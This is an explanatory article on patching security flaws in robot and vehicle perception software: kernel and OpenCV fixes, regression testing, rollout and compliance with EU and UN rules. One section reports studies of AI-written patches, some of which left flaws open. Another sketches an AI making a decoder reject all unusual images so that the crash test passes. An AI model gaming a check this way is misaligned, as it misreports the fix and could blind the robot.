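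Another flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), shows more clearly the stages a fix goes through before it reaches the manufacturer. The flaw is in the Linux kernel and lets an ordinary program gain root privileges. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) gives the disclosure date. The later dates come from Torizon's *Security Notice for Linux kernel CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)* (2026), Ubuntu's *USN-8279-3* (2026) and OSV's *USN-8350-1* (2026). Tegra is NVIDIA's name for the family of chips in Jetson boards, and IGX is its industrial range.

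| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | the flaw becomes public | 0 |
| 13 May | Torizon, which supplies Linux for embedded devices, warns its customers | 14 |
| 25 May | Ubuntu announces a fixed kernel for Tegra IGX systems | 26 |
| 1 June | Ubuntu announces a fixed kernel for other Tegra systems | 33 |

A manufacturer that waited for the last of these kernels was more than a month behind the disclosure before its own tests had begun.

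### Upgrade, backport, remove or contain

A team with OpenCV 4.11.0 has four ways to deal with the uninitialized-pointer flaw in its JPEG 2000 reader.

| Option | What the team does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | moves to OpenCV 4.12.0 | brings other fixes too | other changes may affect perception |
| Backport | adds the fix to 4.11.0 | leaves little to retest | the team has to maintain the patch, and scanners still see 4.11.0 |
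| Remove the decoder | builds OpenCV without JPEG 2000 | also removes flaws nobody has found yet | anything that needs the format stops working |
| Sandbox | decodes images in a restricted process | limits the damage from any decoder flaw | the flaw remains, and a crash still loses the frame |

Backporting is easy here because setting one pointer to zero is enough, but it can be much harder when the fix is part of a larger change. For *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) manually checked developers' original fixes for known C and C++ flaws. Some commits labelled as security fixes had not removed the cause, and many contained unrelated changes, so anyone backporting a fix has to understand it before copying it.

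OpenCV can read JPEG 2000 through either OpenJPEG or an older library, JasPer, so removing the format means turning off both:

```sh
cmake -DWITH_OPENJPEG=OFF -DWITH_JASPER=OFF ../opencv
```

A copy of OpenCV that came with pip keeps its decoder.

For the sandbox, the main program starts a small decoding process that has limited memory and time and can't open files, use the network or start other programs. The main program sends it the compressed bytes, and the decoder writes the pixels to shared memory. The main program copies the frame before comparing its width, height and length with the expected values, because a decoder under an attacker's control could otherwise change the data after the check. At 1920 by 1280 pixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 20 frames a second, this copying moves about 147 megabytes a second, a small load for a Jetson board.

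A sandbox of this kind still shares the kernel with everything else on the computer. Ubuntu warned that an attacker might use Copy Fail to escape from a container. But according to Torizon, the attacker must be able to create sockets (connection points for exchanging data) and run a program that starts with root privileges, such as `sudo`. An image decoder doesn't need to do either, so a sandbox that prevented both would probably have blocked this escape before any kernel update arrived.

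These options also work in combination. A team can sandbox or remove the decoder this week and upgrade OpenCV in the next regular release.

### Why a library update can change detections

A security fix often adds a single check that ordinary images never fail. Upgrading the library to get that fix also brings in every other change since the old version, and some of those changes can alter the pixels that reach the neural network.

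Suppose a program halves a row of four brightness values, 0, 0, 0 and 200, where the 200 is a thin pale pole against a dark background. One common version of bilinear resizing averages each pair, giving 0 and 100. Another measures from the corner of the image and takes the first value of each pair, giving 0 and 0, so the pole disappears. Neither version is a bug. TensorFlow's main resizing function used the second version in TensorFlow 1 and switched to the first in TensorFlow 2.

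Colour conversion has similar choices. Two video standards use different formulas to calculate red from the brightness, Y, and one of the camera's two colour values, V:

BT.601: red = Y + 1.402 × (V − 128)

BT.709: red = Y + 1.575 × (V − 128)

A pixel with Y = 100 and V = 178 converts to a red value of 170 under one colour standard and 179 under the other. If an update changes which standard the library assumes, every brake light changes shade, and the new shades may be absent from the network's training data.

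Rounding differences usually have the smallest effect. One version may round 127.5 to 127 and another to 128. But detectors discard objects whose confidence is below a threshold, so if the threshold is 0.5 and a rounding difference lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.501 to 0.499, the detector no longer reports the pedestrian.

Updating the software that runs the network can also change the network's output, even if the pixels are identical. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) told TensorRT users to move to version 10.16.1. TensorRT normally has to rebuild a network after such an update, and it may choose GPU routines that add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The robot's detector therefore needs retesting even though nobody has retrained it.

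### A regression test with limits

A regression test runs the old and new software on the same inputs and compares the results. The inputs should be recordings from the machine's own cameras, including some made in darkness, rain and low sun, with the objects labelled. Both versions should run on the same model of computer that the machine uses, because a developer's laptop may use different routines.

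The limits below are examples for a pavement delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and processes 20 frames a second. A real team should derive its own limits from its safety analysis before it sees the results.

| Check | Example limit |
|---|---|
| PNG decoding | every pixel identical |
| Resizing and colour conversion | 99.9% of values within 1 level of the old ones, none more than 3 levels away |
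| Pedestrians within 10 metres | no new miss longer than 2 frames |
| All labelled objects | share detected falls by at most 0.1 percentage points |
| False obstacles | no additional emergency stops |
| Time per frame | 99.9% of frames under 45 milliseconds, none over 100 |
| Malformed files | no crash, hang or memory error |

The robot moves 15 centimetres in 2 frames. The time limit still allows a slow frame about every 50 seconds, so the table also needs the absolute maximum.

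An upgrade may fail the pixel check because the new version corrects an old mistake. The team should first confirm that this is the cause, and can then accept the difference if the detection checks pass.

The test also needs enough independent examples. If the new software causes no new misses in *n* separate encounters with pedestrians, the true rate of new misses is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 3,000 encounters, that is 0.1%. Ten thousand frames of one person crossing the road count as roughly one encounter. The calculation assumes that the recordings resemble the places where the robot works.

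### Patches written by AI

A team that has to backport a fix may ask an AI system to write it. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an August 2026 test in which ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to patch six newly disclosed flaws, including Copy Fail. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the real fix. Of the rest, 26.0% repaired the flaw cleanly, 20.1% repaired it but wrongly changed other behaviour, and 53.9% left it unrepaired, added a new vulnerability, or both.

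The better-known figure of 49.3% is part of that 53.9% and covers patches that left at least one exploit path open. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, lists it separately from patches that introduced a new exploit path. The 49.3% probably leaves out patches that did both, in which case the share that left the original flaw open is slightly higher.

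Repairs succeeded least often when the guidance was wrong. Underhill gives success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. 1Password's figure for correct guidance is lower, at 31%, probably because it counts only clean repairs. A robotics team risks giving incorrect guidance if it pastes in a CVE description that points to the wrong decoder, as the one for the OpenCV flaw does.

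The percentages are less reliable than they look because the two models graded their own and each other's patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, cites the paper's own finding that the grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The reference fix for Copy Fail also contained a mistake, which the kernel's developers corrected one commit later. The models repeated it in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them, so the study undercounts new flaws. The study also has no human comparison group, and the human experts who wrote the Copy Fail fix had made the same mistake.

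In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research. She also cites a rebuttal from Trail of Bits, which worked with OpenAI on a patching project the paper examines. 1Password has since acknowledged that the constraints it chose may have limited the models.

PatchBench is a stronger test for this purpose because it covers only C and C++ and runs the patched programs. Shen and colleagues gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws to patch. The best three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of cases. The rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other crashing inputs for the same flaws. It fell to about half when they also required normal behaviour to stay the same. They had chosen flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed, so the rates for typical flaws may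 be higher.

Other tests found a similar gap. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University study of 112 bugs. The newest model tested stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs, but its patches passed the maintainers' tests for about 61%. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports the most favourable result. By the team's manual review, the best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of 63 flaws, up from 33 for a 2025 agent.

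Stronger models have come out since, so these rates are probably too low for current systems. The tests are still a good guide to checking a patch. An AI system could stop an image decoder from crashing by making it reject every image with unusual dimensions, but this could also blind a robot whose camera uses those dimensions. The team should try several files that trigger the crash, run the regression test on ordinary recordings and have someone who knows the decoder read the change.

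### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. Many carmakers use a voluntary standard, ISO/SAE 21434, to meet the regulation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a device or network, but exempts some that have their own safety laws.

| | Road vehicles | Drones | Robots |
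|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | cars, vans, trucks and buses, and trailers with electronic control units | no | no |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | electronic systems of series-production vehicles | no | no |
| Cyber Resilience Act | not those under the EU's main vehicle-approval rules | yes, unless certified under EU aviation law | yes, if they connect to a device or network |

The Act also excludes products made only for defence. A pavement delivery robot is not normally approved as a road vehicle, so the Act covers it even though it uses much the same perception software as a car.

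UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks and new vulnerabilities, including in vehicles already on the road, and to respond within a reasonable time, but it doesn't set a number of days for a fix. Manufacturers must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. A companion, Regulation 156, requires them to assess whether a software update affects safety or the vehicle's approval, keep records of software versions, and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle with its old software or in a safe state.

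ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to monitor security information, evaluate weaknesses, and plan for incidents and updates until support ends. It sets no deadlines for notifying a regulator.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** has the strictest deadlines. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) limits them to actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. A flaw that only the manufacturer's own fuzzer has triggered does not count. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the deadlines:

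- an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, or, for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification

The reports go through an online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA. The platform's first version accepts reports only through a web form, so companies can't yet submit them automatically. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains.

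Early reports also make leaks more likely. The European Commission has set conditions under which a national team may delay passing a report to other countries' teams.

The reporting requirement applies to products already on sale, and national market surveillance authorities enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main obligations start, manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM, deal with vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

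Mondaq notes that products placed on the market before that date come under the main obligations only if someone substantially modifies them. A warehouse robot sold in November 2027 could therefore work for ten years without the Act requiring a security update, although its maker would have to report attacks on it.

### Fast patching and safety validation

The 24-hour deadline is for a warning, and no rule here requires a manufacturer to install an untested fix in a day. Manufacturers have good reason to be cautious, because a faulty update reaches the whole fleet through a channel that every machine accepts, while an attacker usually needs some way to reach each machine. But if testing takes three months, a reachable flaw stays open for that long after it becomes public.

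Teams can often avoid this choice by reducing the exposure first. After the Jeep research in 2015, the mobile network blocked the traffic that the attack needed, which protected cars before their owners installed anything. A robot maker might switch off remote viewing or stop accepting a rare image format. Such a change still needs testing, but much less than a new version of OpenCV does. If no such measure exists, and someone is already exploiting a flaw that could injure people, the maker should take the machines out of service until the update is ready.

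Manufacturers also limit the risk by updating a few machines first, though this catches only common problems. Suppose a maker has 5,000 robots that each work 10 hours a day, and an update causes a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours. A two-day trial on 50 robots gives 1,000 hours of operation, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − e^(−1,000/10,000) ≈ 9.5%.

The whole fleet would then have about five such faults a day. A short trial is good for finding robots that fail to start or lose their camera. To find rare perception errors, the maker needs the recorded encounters from the regression test, and it should expand the rollout in steps.

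### Evidence that the fleet has the fix

Publishing an update makes a fix available, but even a machine that has downloaded it may not have installed it. Many robots hold two copies of their system software. The updater writes the new version over the idle copy, checks its signature and restarts the robot while it is parked. If the perception software then fails to start, the robot goes back to the old copy, which still has the flaw.

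The manufacturer therefore needs each machine to report, after restarting, which software it is running. Suppose 1,000 robots are in use. If 940 report the new version, 30 have downloaded it but not restarted, 10 have gone back to the old version and 20 have not connected for a month, the fix is running on 94% of the fleet. Counting downloads would give 98%, and leaving out the 20 robots that have not connected would hide the ones most likely to stay vulnerable.

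Even the right package version can mislead. When Linux replaces a library file, a program that is already running keeps using the old one until it restarts. This command lists the processes on a robot that still use a replaced copy of OpenJPEG:

```sh
sudo grep -l 'libopenjp2.*(deleted)' /proc/[0-9]*/maps
```

The result should be empty, although the command can't detect copies that are statically linked into another program. For those, the manufacturer has to use a checksum to match each robot's report to a software image, and keep that image's SBOM and test results. It should also test the file that caused the original crash on a machine with the same software image.

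A robot that an attacker already controls can send a false report. Some computers have a security chip that records a checksum of each piece of software as the machine starts and signs the result, which makes a false report much harder to produce. In the United States, car manufacturers must also tell NHTSA each quarter how many recalled vehicles they have repaired, and outsiders can look at these figures. Most drones and warehouse robots have no equivalent public count, so a customer has to ask the maker how many machines run the fixed version and how many have not reported.
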